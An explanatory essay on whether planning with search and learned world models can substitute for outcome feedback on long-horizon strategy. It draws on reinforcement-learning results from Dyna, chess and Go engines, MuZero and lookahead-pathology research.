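# Search and Learned World Models as Substitutes for Trained Strategic Skill

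## The shortage of feedback on long plans and the proposal to plan instead

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts itself so that rewarded behaviour becomes more common. This method has produced programs that play chess and Go better than any person, and it now supplies much of language models' skill in mathematics and programming. In all of these fields a trainer can quickly find out whether an attempt succeeded, but feedback on long-term strategy is slow. A company that commits to a ten-year plan has to wait about ten years to learn whether the plan was good, and the answer may be unclear even then.

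Some researchers conclude that AI systems will have little advantage in strategy, partly because they will get little feedback on it. Others answer that a system doesn't need to have practised long strategies if it can work them out. It could use a learned model of the world to predict the consequences of many possible plans, then act on the plan with the best predicted consequences. Which side is right depends on what such a system would still have to learn from real results.

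### The parts of a planning system

Suppose a maker of industrial pumps wants a strategy for the next decade. It could hire an executive with thirty years in the trade, who looks at the order book and the competition and knows what to do. Her judgement works much like a *policy*, a learned rule that maps a situation directly to an action. The firm could instead build a *world model*, a tool that takes the firm's present situation and a proposed move, such as buying a supplier, and predicts the situation that follows. If the firm feeds each predicted situation back into the model with a further move, it gets a *rollout*, a simulated sequence of actions and consequences.

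*Search* is computation, done at the time of a decision, that generates and compares many possible courses of action. The comparison requires a score for each imagined outcome, which the *evaluator* supplies. The evaluator might be a fixed rule (such as profit in year ten), the board of directors, another AI model, or a *value function*, a learned estimate of the total future reward from a given situation.

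According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, researchers apply the term "world model" to video generators, robot simulators and game-playing agents without agreeing on what such a model should predict. For planning, the most important requirement is that the model take an action as an input. A program that produces a plausible future without taking actions into account can't help anyone choose between two plans.

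The executive learned her job from *outcome feedback*, a training signal from what happened after people carried out a plan. *Ground truth* is a broader term for any reliable record or test of whether an answer or plan was good. A task or plan is *long-horizon* if its result is known only after many steps or a long time.

### Why results teach so little about strategy

The late 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman, distinguishes short-term from long-term goals by when the work can be judged. Engineers can test a bridge design for strength before construction begins, but nobody can confidently assess a strategy for maximising a company's market value over a decade until the company has carried it out.

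Waiting for results only partly solves the problem, because there are few cases and it is hard to tell what caused each outcome. A firm follows one strategy at a time, in one economy and against one set of rivals, so no one can observe what another strategy would have achieved. Barak and Edelman mention Steve Jobs, who had very different results at Apple and at NeXT, his other computer company, although the two settings look similar. They also mention Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, as a case in which success is hard to tell from failure even in hindsight.

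Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five properties that make a task easy to train on. People agree on what a good solution is, a solution can be checked in seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check closely tracks real quality, and it ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them. The pump-maker's strategy has the last property, since market value is a number, but does badly on the other four. Shareholders and employees may want different things, the check takes ten years, the firm cannot test a thousand strategies at once, and a change in interest rates may affect the result more than the strategy does. Wei's "law" is that ease of training is proportional to how verifiable a task is. He draws this rule of thumb from the history of AI benchmarks and does not measure the proportion. The *ground-truth bottleneck* is the broader claim that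 AI skill is held back wherever there is no reliable and timely test of success.

### The exponential claim

Barak and Edelman add a mathematical reason for pessimism. Suppose a system chooses a sequence of actions and receives a single reward after H steps. If each step has probability *d* of leading to a dead end, the share of attempts that reach the end is (1 − *d*)^H. When *d* is 10%, about 0.5% of attempts (roughly one in 194) get through 50 steps, and about one in 38,000 get through 100. Every failed attempt receives the same reward of zero, whether it went wrong at step 3 or step 49.

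*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this problem by modeling a task as *n* intermediate points, each of which the system reaches with probability *p* once it has the prerequisites. With a reward only at the end, the signal-to-noise ratio of the training update shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2). This is because, if the whole attempt succeeds with probability *q* = p^n, the average update is proportional to *q* and its random spread is roughly proportional to √*q*, so their ratio is proportional to √*q*. For *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 50, √*q* is about 0.07. The number of attempts needed to average out the noise grows as 1/*q*, which is again a factor of 194. In one of the paper's simulated tasks, a single success took more than 12 million samples.

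The shortage can also be measured in bits of information. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, however long the attempt was. A firm that learned only whether its ten-year strategy had worked would get at most one bit per decade. Toby Ord, in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, estimates that training on the longest reasoning chains yields less than one bit per 10,000 tokens, the word fragments in which a language model writes.

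Feedback can be scarce even on fairly short tasks. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) reports on a small language model trained in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, with a standard method that rewards only complete success. The model succeeded on 76.7% of tasks that need at most four actions and on 53.5% of tasks that need more than seven. Over 73% of the samples gave no learning signal. Many of these had made real progress before failing but received the same zero reward as hopeless attempts, so training also penalised good early steps for later mistakes. Longer chores may be harder for other reasons too, but when the researchers rewarded milestones, the share of usable samples rose from 23.7% to 82.0% and the gains were largest on the long tasks. This suggests that a lack of feedback caused a good part of the difficulty.

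The exponential decay is very sensitive to skill. If the chance of a dead end at each step is halved to 5%, about 7.7% of attempts survive 50 steps, fifteen times as many as before. The decay also assumes that training starts at full length and gives a reward only at the end, but both conditions can be changed. When Fu and colleagues reward each intermediate point as the system reaches it, the exponential decay disappears. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, get a similar benefit from a curriculum. They chained primary-school arithmetic problems so that each answer feeds into the next problem, and trained a model on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. Accuracy on five-problem chains rose from 3.57% to 9.82%, while training on five-problem chains alone brought no improvement. In their theoretical analysis, the curriculum reduces the number of samples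 needed by an exponential factor.

Each remedy depends on having correct answers, which limits its use for strategy. Fu and colleagues extract their intermediate points from a reference solution, and the arithmetic chains have a correct answer at every length. The pump-maker has no reference solution for year three. It can set a milestone, such as a certain market share, but only by guessing what leads to success in year ten.

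Barak and Edelman note another advantage of games. A chess program can try a move, see what follows, and reset the board to try another. A firm cannot do this with a real market, but it could with a simulated one if the simulation were good enough.

### Craik's models and Sutton's Dyna

The idea of planning with a model is older than machine learning. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Craik (1943) proposed that thinking consists of running a "small-scale model" of reality, on which an organism can try out alternatives and choose the best before it acts. He compared this to the designers of the liner *Queen Mary* testing a model in a tank because it was cheaper than building ships, and to an engineer reasoning about a bridge instead of building several and sending a train over each. In the same chapter, Craik warned that a working model is bound to break down somewhere because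 it differs from the thing it imitates.

Around 1990 the computer scientist Richard Sutton turned this into an algorithm called Dyna. His paper *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* tested it in a maze on a 6-by-9 grid, with a reward of 1 at the goal and none elsewhere. After each real step, the program updated its model of the maze, then took a number of simulated steps in that model and learned from them as if they were real. Without simulated steps, each early trip extended the known route back from the goal by only one step. With 100 simulated steps for every real one, the program had generally found the best route by its fourth trip. Simulation saved a great deal of real experience, but the program still had to find the reward in the maze before it could simulate finding it again. When Sutton later blocked a short route that the programs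 had learned and opened a longer one, one version of Dyna earned almost no further reward, while two others found the detour after about 800 steps.

### A plan that no record contains

Dyna uses simulated experience to improve a policy. A system can also use its model when it makes a decision, which gives it an advantage over a system that only imitates. Suppose, for example, that the available records cover three firms, and each record describes a single year.

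| Firm | Situation | Move | Situation a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | small pump-maker | licenses its patent | cash in hand |
| A | cash in hand | pays a dividend | small pump-maker |
| B | cash in hand | buys its supplier | low costs |
| B | low costs | sells the supplier | cash in hand |
| C | low costs | cuts prices | market leader |

No firm in the table went from small pump-maker to market leader. An imitator that copies what firms did in each situation would license the patent, then pay a dividend half the time. If it bought the supplier instead, it would sell it again half the time. It would reach leadership in three years only by luck, with probability ½ × ½, or one in four. If nine in ten firms had made the unhelpful move at each of these two choices, the probability would be one in a hundred.

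A system whose world model has learned these five transitions can instead use search to simulate all three possible sequences of three moves from the starting point. Two end with cash in hand. The third is to license the patent, buy the supplier, and cut prices, which ends in market leadership. An evaluator that ranks leadership highest selects this third sequence, so the system finds the plan without anyone having had to carry it out in full.

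The example works only on two conditions. First, "cash in hand" has to mean the same thing for firm A as for firm B. If B's purchase succeeded because the supplier's owner was a friend, the plan fails where it switches from one firm's history to the other's, and there are no data on that step. Second, someone has to judge how good it is to be market leader, because the table has no column for that. If price cuts lead to a market leadership that loses money, the records will not show it.

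Real systems can do this. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (2025) compares ways of learning from records that contain no rewards. Planning with a learned model worked well with poor-quality data and generalised best to new layouts and tasks. Another method could also join pieces of different histories, though it needed more data. However, prediction errors accumulated during planning, and evaluation was about 100 times slower than with methods that use no model.

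### Five premises and a rival thesis

In the comments on Barak and Edelman's essay, one participant replied that language models, though trained only to predict the next word, already have a reasonable understanding of how the world develops over long periods. The participant named explicit search or planning as one way to steer a system towards good outcomes. The full argument for using planning as a substitute for long-horizon feedback has five premises.

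1. Search can stand in for trained skill. A system that compares many courses of action, or reasons about them at length, can do as well as one that learned good moves through long practice. It pays in *inference-time compute*, the computation spent on answering or acting as opposed to training.
2. A system can learn a good enough world model without long-horizon outcome feedback, for instance from one-year records or from ordinary text and video. MuZero, a game-playing program that plans in a model it learned itself, leaves this open, because its training used the results of games.
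3. An evaluator can judge imagined outcomes without access to real ones.
4. The method extends to tasks that people describe in language, where there is no board and no list of legal moves.
5. The world of strategy is predictable enough to plan in, which Barak and Edelman doubt.

Success at chess mainly supports the claim about search. The rules of chess are a perfect world model and checkmate is a perfect evaluator, so a chess program starts with what the pump-maker would have to learn.

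The rival thesis is that planning only changes where ground truth is needed. A system that never learns from the results of ten-year strategies still needs a model that is accurate over ten years and an evaluator that can recognise a good outcome. Errors in either can lead to a bad plan, and the model's errors compound. If each one-year prediction is right nine times in ten, errors are independent and nobody corrects course along the way, a three-year forecast is right about 73% of the time and a 50-year forecast about 0.5% of the time.

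Search can make this worse. Another comment in the same discussion points out that when a learned measure approximates the true one, maximising the learned measure pushes towards cases where the two differ. Suppose a thousand plans are equally good and the evaluator misjudges each by a random, normally distributed amount. The top-scoring plan will be the one with the largest error in its favour, and its score will be, on average, about 3.2 standard deviations too high. With only ten plans, the average overestimate is about 1.5 standard deviations. Researchers call this *model exploitation* when the error is in the world model and the system chooses a plan because the model overestimates how well it will turn out.

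Barak and Edelman find it plausible that leaders will use AI to simulate the effects of their decisions, so long as people evaluate the results. They are sceptical of an AI chief executive whose strategy people can check only by following it for years. Even if the rival thesis is right, planning could be very useful, because one-year records are far more plentiful than ten-year ones and the ground truth that a world model needs may be much easier to collect. Ground truth for the evaluator is harder to collect, because the outcomes it has to score are still ten years away.

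## Search when the rules are known

Board games are a clean test of whether search can substitute for trained skill. A program that has the rules of chess can compute the exact position that follows any move, so a bad decision can only come from how it searches or how it evaluates positions where the game is undecided.

### Minimax and Deep Blue

The classical method is *minimax*, which assumes that each player makes their own best move. The program builds a tree of possible moves and replies and scores the positions at the ends. It then works backwards, taking the highest available score on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's. *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) gives a small example. After move B, the opponent can reach a position worth −5 or one worth 2. After move C, the opponent's options are worth 3 and 1. B is therefore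 worth −5 and C is worth 1, so the program plays C. If it had examined C first, it could have dropped B as soon as it found the −5, because the other reply can't make B any better. This shortcut, called *alpha-beta pruning*, saves work without changing the move chosen.

A minimax search that followed every line to the end of the game would play perfectly without training. Chess has far too many lines for that, so programs stop at some depth d and estimate how good the positions there are. The value of a position s searched to depth d, written V(s, d), is the maximum of V(s′, d − 1) over all positions s′ one move away if it is the program's turn, and the minimum if it is the opponent's. V(s, 0) is the estimate. If the game has ended at s, the true result is used instead at any depth.

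IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined this kind of search with an evaluator that its engineers had largely written by hand. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022), a key reason for its success was hardware that made deeper trees practical. Searching deeper thus made up for much that the engineers could not write into the evaluator. The knowledge they did write in, such as the value of a bishop, came from people's long experience of winning and losing at chess, so outcome feedback entered the machine through its designers. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), which introduced AlphaZero, a later program that taught itself chess, notes that such systems are highly tuned to one game and need significant human effort to be adapted to other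 problems.

Minimax is still in use. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) names Stockfish 17 as the strongest chess program of its time. Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, with a small neural network to help judge positions. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* that the previous version's network learned from the scores of an older Stockfish that used human rules of thumb.

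### Monte Carlo tree search

In Go, hand-written evaluators never worked nearly as well. *Monte Carlo tree search*, introduced in 2006, doesn't need one because it plays simulated games to the end and counts who wins. It repeats four steps until time runs out.

1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program moves down the part of the tree that it has already built, choosing one move at each level.
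2. Expansion: when it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds that position.
3. Rollout: from there it plays random or nearly random moves for both sides until the game ends.
4. Backup: it adds the result to the running average of every position that it passed through.

The difficult step is selection, because the program has to divide its time between moves that have done well so far and moves that it has hardly tried. The usual rule, UCT (for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees"), picks the move with the highest value of

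Q(s′) + *c* · √( ln n(s) / n(s′) )

Here s is the current position and s′ is the position the move leads to. Q(s′) is the average result so far from s′, n is the number of visits to a position, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The second term is large for a move the program has rarely tried and shrinks each time the program tries it.

Suppose a player has three possible moves and the program has run ten simulations, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. Move A has won three of its five simulations, so with *c* = 1 it scores 0.60 + √(ln 10 / 5), or 1.28.

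| Move | Wins after 10 simulations | UCT score | Wins after 11 simulations | UCT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 5 | 1.28 | 3 of 5 | 1.29 |
| B | 2 of 3 | 1.54 | 2 of 4 | 1.27 |
| C | 0 of 2 | 1.07 | 0 of 2 | 1.09 |

B has the highest score, so the eleventh simulation goes there. The program has tried each of the opponent's two replies to B once. One led to a win for the player and the other to a loss. On the opponent's turn, the program applies the same formula from the opponent's side, so it follows the reply that led to the player's loss. It adds a new position below that reply and plays random moves to the end of the game, and the player loses again. After the backup, B has two wins in four simulations and A has the highest score, so the twelfth simulation goes to A. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has visited most often or the one with the best average result.

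With unlimited simulations, UCT finds the best move. Nguyen and Ramanujan cite the 2006 proof of this and a 2007 result that the time needed can, in the worst case, grow faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree. UCT also tends to misjudge positions in which a short forced sequence loses the game. Such traps are common in chess, which may help explain why alpha-beta search remained in use so long in chess programs.

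In its purest form, the method needs only a program that can apply the rules, without training or an evaluator for unfinished positions. MoGo, an early Go program, reached master level on a small 9-by-9 board in 2008. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues credit the early tree-search programs with strong amateur play in Go more generally, but say they relied on substantial expertise, because hand-made features guided both the rollouts and the choice of moves within the tree. Random play to the end of a game gives a true result, but it is a poor guide to what good players would do from the same position, so the programs needed human knowledge to make the rollouts more realistic.

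### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that replaced the rollouts and the human knowledge with a neural network. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each move and an estimate *v* of who will win. The tree search uses the probabilities to decide which moves to explore, replacing UCT's second term with a bonus proportional to P · √N / (1 + n), where P is the network's probability for the move, N the number of visits to the position and n the number of visits to the move. When the search reaches a new position, it uses *v* as the result instead of playing the game out.

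To measure how much the search contributed, the researchers also entered the network in their tournament without search, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability. They rated the players on the *Elo* scale, where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games. The network alone rated 3,055, and the full program, with five seconds per move, rated 5,185. Under the usual Elo formula, that gap of 2,130 points implies odds of about 200,000 to 1, although nobody can test odds that long by direct play.

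The network alone was still a strong player. AlphaGo Fan, which used search and 176 graphics processors to beat the European champion in 2015, had an Elo rating of 3,144 in the same tournament. At those ratings, the network alone would be expected to win more than a third of its games against AlphaGo Fan.

Ruoss and colleagues made a similar comparison in chess, using 400 simulations per move for AlphaZero and for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program with the same design. They tested each program's move probabilities and position estimates separately. The Go and chess ratings are on different scales, so ratings can only be compared within a row.

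| Program | Move probabilities alone | Position estimates alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | not tested | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Search improved every one of these players by more than 400 points. But the figures without search do not show what a network could learn without it, because search also supplied the training data. AlphaGo Zero began with random play and trained only on games against itself. At each move it ran a tree search (1,600 simulations, taking about 0.4 seconds), which usually found better moves than the network had proposed. After each game, training adjusted the network to reduce

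(*z* − *v*)² − π · log *p*

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here *z* is the actual result of the game (+1 or −1), *p* is the network's move probabilities and π is the share of visits that the search gave to each move. The first term makes the estimate *v* match the results, and the second makes the network imitate the search. The improved network then guides a stronger search, which produces better data for the next round.

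This loop eases the shortage of feedback on long tasks. A game of Go yields only one result, while the search provides recommended probabilities for the possible moves at every turn. But those probabilities depend on the estimates *v*, which come from the results of finished games. In the main run, AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games in 40 days.

In the same paper, the researchers tested imitation by training an identical network to predict human experts' moves. This network became better than the self-taught one at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program became the stronger player within 24 hours of training. Search had found moves that the human games could not have taught it, which is the advantage over imitation that advocates of planning claim.

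### How much training a search can replace

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how computation spent on training trades off against computation spent on search. He used Hex, a game in which two players place stones on a rhombic board and the first to connect their two sides wins. Another program can play Hex perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9, which gave Jones a fixed standard for comparison. He trained about 200 networks of different sizes with the AlphaZero method and saved copies at many stages of training. On the 9-by-9 board, he let the copies search trees of between 1 and 512 positions per move.

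For each tenfold increase in training compute, a program could reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the inference-time compute, until the search was down to a single position. A program with a tenth of the training therefore needs about fifteen times as much search, and one with a hundredth needs about 225 times as much. At this rate, going from the smallest search in the experiment to the largest makes up for a roughly 200-fold cut in training.

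Jones had expected that improving play would take much less computation at the time of a move than in training, and the nearly even exchange surprised him. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them. Training benefits every later decision, so it suits a chess program that will play millions of moves. The pump-maker of the previous section makes a major strategic choice perhaps once a decade, so search could take less computation in total even if the exchange rate favours training.

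The rate comes from one simple game, and every network had already learned from the results of self-play. Jones's experiment therefore shows how far search can replace additional training, but it included no untrained player. The link between training compute and strength seems to hold in other games too. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago, another board game.

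### Chess without search

If search and training are interchangeable, a large enough network should play well without search. Ruoss and colleagues tested this using 10 million human games from the website Lichess. They had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every position, with a limit of 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion scores, which would take a single machine about 24 years to compute. The researchers then trained a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) with 270 million parameters to predict a move's score from the position. The program predicts a score for each legal move and plays the highest-scoring one.

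The model reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, and only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in its training data, so memorization cannot explain the result. It did worse against other programs, where its rating was 2,299, compared with 2,713 for the version of Stockfish that had supplied the scores. The researchers suggest several reasons for this, including that programs exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do.

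The network trained by Ruoss and colleagues learned to approximate the results of searches that Stockfish had already carried out. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, describes Ruoss's work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer. Ruoss and colleagues note that their method needs a strong source of answers and is unlikely to do much better than that source.

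Leela Chess Zero's own networks are trained through self-play, which also involves search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies one of them, BT4, which was trained on games in which Monte Carlo tree search chose the moves. BT4 plays at grandmaster level using only its move probabilities. Both programs can therefore play without search, but both were trained with it.

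The searchless program of Ruoss and colleagues judged single moves very well, but it also had trouble finishing won games. Any move that led to a forced win received a score close to 100%, so the program could not distinguish a checkmate in three moves from one in five. It had no memory of its earlier moves, and it sometimes switched from one winning plan to another until it drew or even lost. The researchers fixed this by using Stockfish, which searches, to choose the move whenever the five best moves all scored above 99%.

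### When looking further ahead makes decisions worse

Nau (1980) proved in *Pathology on Game Trees* that more search does not always produce stronger play. He considered an infinite family of games in which, wherever the choice matters, a player has *m* good moves and *n* bad ones. A program searches to a fixed depth with minimax and scores the positions there with an evaluator that makes independent random errors. For nearly all evaluators and nearly all values of *m* and *n*, as the search gets deeper, the probability of choosing a good move approaches *m*/(*m* + *n*), the same as picking at random. This happens because all the moves become increasingly likely to receive the same score, so the program cannot tell good moves from bad ones.

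Zuckerman and colleagues show how the errors build up over a single step. Take a position with two possible moves and an evaluator that mistakes a win for a loss, or a loss for a win, 10% of the time. If the program scores the position directly, it is wrong 10% of the time. If it instead looks one move ahead and takes the better score, the error depends on the true situation:

- If both moves win, the program misjudges the position only when it misjudges both moves, which happens 1% of the time.
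- If one move wins and the other loses, it has to miss the winning move and judge the losing one correctly, which happens 9% of the time.
- If both moves lose, one mistake is enough to make the position look won, and this happens 19% of the time.

Looking ahead makes the program more accurate when it has a winning move but nearly doubles its error rate when it has none. Because the program takes the best score, one overrated move is enough to mislead it, just as one overrated plan can mislead a planner.

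In practice, deeper search has nearly always improved chess programs. Nau noted this in 1980, although his model predicted that deeper search could make decisions worse. Later work explains much of the conflict. In real games, neighbouring positions tend to have similar values, so the evaluator's errors are less independent than his model assumed. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) finds that a more suitable model of the errors is enough to make the harmful effect disappear. Deeper search is most likely to make decisions worse where each position offers many moves, where the evaluator has only a few possible scores, and where one move can turn a good position into a bad one.

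Deeper search does hurt in some real positions. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) examined this effect in chess endgames, the African board game kalah and the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle for one player. Zuckerman and colleagues report that, in that study, deeper search hurt in 5.5% to 9.2% of the endgame positions and in 19.7% of the puzzle positions. In versions of kalah with enough moves to choose from, it hurt throughout the game. The puzzle result matters most for planning in general, because it shows that the effect does not depend on having an opponent.

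Monte Carlo tree search has its own weakness, because it averages results where minimax would take the best one. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that UCT can get worse with more search even if its evaluator is perfect. In the games they consider, each position has at most one winning move. If the program explores too evenly, it finds nearly the same mixture of wins and losses further down the good and bad branches, and their averages become hard to tell apart. However, the proof requires an extremely high exploration constant, *c*. For a search of 1,000 positions, *c* would have to be above 8,000, whereas it was 1 in the worked example. Their experiments suggest that the problem also arises in a wider range of artificial games.

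Nobody has measured how often a search over business strategies would suffer from this, but the conditions are unfavourable. The pump-maker has far more options each year than a chess player has moves. Its evaluator may do little more than label positions "promising" or "unpromising", and a single bad acquisition can ruin a good position. Nau's theorem stops applying once the search reaches the end of the game, where true results replace the estimates, but a simulation of the firm never reaches a true result.

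### Where the results come from

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge they gave AlphaGo Zero, to show what would have to be replaced for a different game. The first item is the complete rules of Go, which the program uses to work out the position after each move, determine which moves are legal, and score every finished game. The researchers thus supplied the whole world model and the final evaluator, and the program learned everything else.

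When the rules are known, simulating games to get real outcomes costs almost nothing. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games in 40 days, or about eight per second. Because a simulated game of Go follows the same rules as a tournament game, each result was as reliable as a tournament result, and a lost game cost only electricity. A rollout-based program simulates games in the same way, but when choosing a move instead of during training.

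The first premise of the argument therefore holds up well in these games, within limits. Search can replace a lot of training and find moves that no person has played. In all of these systems, though, the standard of success came from the rules, either directly or through people and programs that had learned from finished games. If a firm wrote rules for an imaginary pump market, including a formula for the final score, a program would probably become very good at that game, but not necessarily at competing in the real market.

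Even in Go, the researchers had to choose the scoring rule carefully. Human players usually stop when both can see who owns which territory, and their usual scoring rules are not well defined if a game ends before the boundaries are settled. A program that plays at random often stops too early, so the researchers used Tromp-Taylor scoring, which gives a definite result for any final position. The pump-maker has no equivalent rule for scoring a company whose largest investments are still unfinished in year ten.

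## Planning in learned models: MuZero and Dreamer

AlphaGo Zero started with a perfect world model, but the argument's second premise is that a system can learn a good enough one without feedback on long-term outcomes. Two lines of work show that planning in a learned model is possible. MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind program, searches in a model it has learned. Dreamer, a series of programs, trains a policy inside a learned model and has found diamonds in the video game Minecraft. Whether these programs also support the claim about feedback depends on which signals they were trained on.

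### MuZero's three functions

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules in AlphaZero's search with a model made up of three learned functions.

- The encoding function turns recent observations into a list of numbers, the *hidden state*. In Go, the observations are the last eight board positions. In Atari video games, they are the last 32 screen images and the actions that led to them.
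- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the total future reward.

To examine a line of three moves, MuZero encodes the current board once, applies the dynamics function three times, and then uses the prediction function to estimate who will win. It never reconstructs the boards in between. The tree search is otherwise much like AlphaZero's, with 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. MuZero receives the legal moves from the game only for the actual position. The search could try an illegal move deeper in the tree, but the network soon learns to give these moves very little probability because they never occur in its training games.

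For training, the program takes a stretch of a real game, encodes the first position, and feeds in the next five moves that the players made. It then adjusts all three functions together to reduce the sum, over *k* = 0 to 5 moves, of

ℓ(*u*ₖ, *r*ₖ) + ℓ(*z*ₖ, *v*ₖ) + ℓ(πₖ, *p*ₖ)

plus a small penalty on large weights. Each ℓ measures the error between a target and a prediction. The predictions after *k* moves are the reward *r*, the value *v* and the move probabilities *p*. Their targets are the reward *u* that the game actually gave, a value target *z*, and the share of visits π that the tree search gave to each move.

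Long-term results enter through *z*. In chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), *z* is the final result of the game, as it was for AlphaGo Zero. These games have no rewards along the way, so the researchers leave out the reward term. An Atari game can last 30 minutes, or 108,000 frames, so there *z* adds up only the next ten rewards and uses an estimate for the rest:

*z*ₜ = *u*ₜ₊₁ + γ*u*ₜ₊₂ + … + γ⁹*u*ₜ₊₁₀ + γ¹⁰νₜ₊₁₀

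The last term, ν, is the search's estimate of the future reward from that point. The discount factor γ, set to 0.997 here, makes later rewards count slightly less. Using one estimate as part of the training target for another is called *bootstrapping*.

MuZero's training never compares an imagined board with a real one. Rewards and results shape the model directly through the reward target *u* and the value target *z*, and indirectly through the policy target π, because the search that produces π depends on value estimates. Without game results, MuZero would have no useful model of Go. Its success shows that a program can plan without being given the rules, but it still learns its world model from outcome feedback.

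### What a reward-trained model leaves out

Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explains why such a model can work. Many planning methods rely on the *Bellman update*, which sets the value of a situation *s* to the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the situation *s*′ that follows:

*v*(*s*) ← E[*r* + γ*v*(*s*′)]

Two models are *value equivalent* for a given set of policies and value functions if they produce the same updates for all of them, even if the models differ in every other way. *Proper Value Equivalence (2021)*, a follow-up paper, points out that a model can therefore ignore parts of the environment that don't affect the task.

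For the pump-maker, a model trained only on profit could save effort by leaving out the colour of the pumps. It might also leave out the number of employees if that didn't help predict profit. If the board later wanted to avoid redundancies, the model might be unable to compare plans on that basis. A model that predicts observations would be more likely to contain the missing information, but it would also use capacity on the colour of the pumps.

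MuZero's original dynamics function is also limited for business planning because it predicts only one next state for each move, so it doesn't represent chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, lists later MuZero-style work on environments with random events, on complex sets of actions and on learning from fixed records.

### How well MuZero plays

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Its model also still worked in much longer searches than those used in training. When Schrittwieser and colleagues raised the search time in Go from about 0.1 seconds per move to 10 seconds, MuZero still played as well as AlphaZero, which searched using the true rules.

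The researchers also trained MuZero separately on each of 57 Atari games. In the median game, its lead over random play was about 20 times a human tester's. This took 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of continuous play. A version that also learned from new searches of old experience needed only 200 million frames, about 39 days of play, to reach a median of about seven times the human lead. Extra search during play helped much less than in Go, and the gains stopped at around 100 simulations per move. The researchers suggest this was because the model was less accurate in Atari.

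Planning in a learned model didn't help MuZero discover rewards that it had never received. MuZero scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where human testers average 4,753 points, and almost zero in Venture, where they average 1,188. Random play scores zero in both games, so an untrained program gets no rewards to learn from. This probably explains the failures, although the researchers did not test that explanation. R2D2, an earlier program with no world model, scored about 2,000 points in each game.

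### Whether search helps in training or in play

MuZero searches both while it trains and while it plays. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested these uses separately in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, using eight tasks, including Atari games, 9-by-9 Go, simulated robots, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They compared versions of MuZero on a scale where an untrained network scores 0% and the full program scores 100%.

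| How the program used search | Median score |
|---|---|
| One step of lookahead, for training targets only | 46.7% |
| Full search to compute training targets | 68.5% |
| Full search to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| Full search for both | 90.3% |
| Full search for both, and for play after training | 100% |

Search mostly helped MuZero acquire skill during training. Search after training added little in most of the tasks, though it was important in Go and in Acrobot, where the program has to swing up a two-part pendulum. Training with search trees only two steps deep gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. This weakens the case for the first premise outside board games, because search seldom replaced trained skill when MuZero made decisions.

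To see how much errors in the learned model mattered, Hamrick and colleagues let the trained programs search in the real simulator instead. The median gain over ordinary MuZero was only about two percentage points. When they switched to a breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn instead of favouring those the policy recommends, performance collapsed, even with the real simulator. In Sokoban, which has five possible actions, trying each action once and taking the one with the highest estimated value was far worse than following the policy without any search.

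The value function is the likely cause. It had learned mainly from situations that the policy brought about, so its errors were larger after unusual actions. A search that picks the highest-scoring action favours actions that the value function overrates, even if the world model is perfect.

Planning also did little to help the programs transfer their skill to new settings. The researchers trained programs on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simple version of Pac-Man and tested them on different kinds of maze. Search in the learned model improved performance very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, after which performance fell sharply. Search in the real simulator helped more, but the programs still performed well below the level they would have reached by training on the new mazes.

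### How the model judges unfamiliar plans

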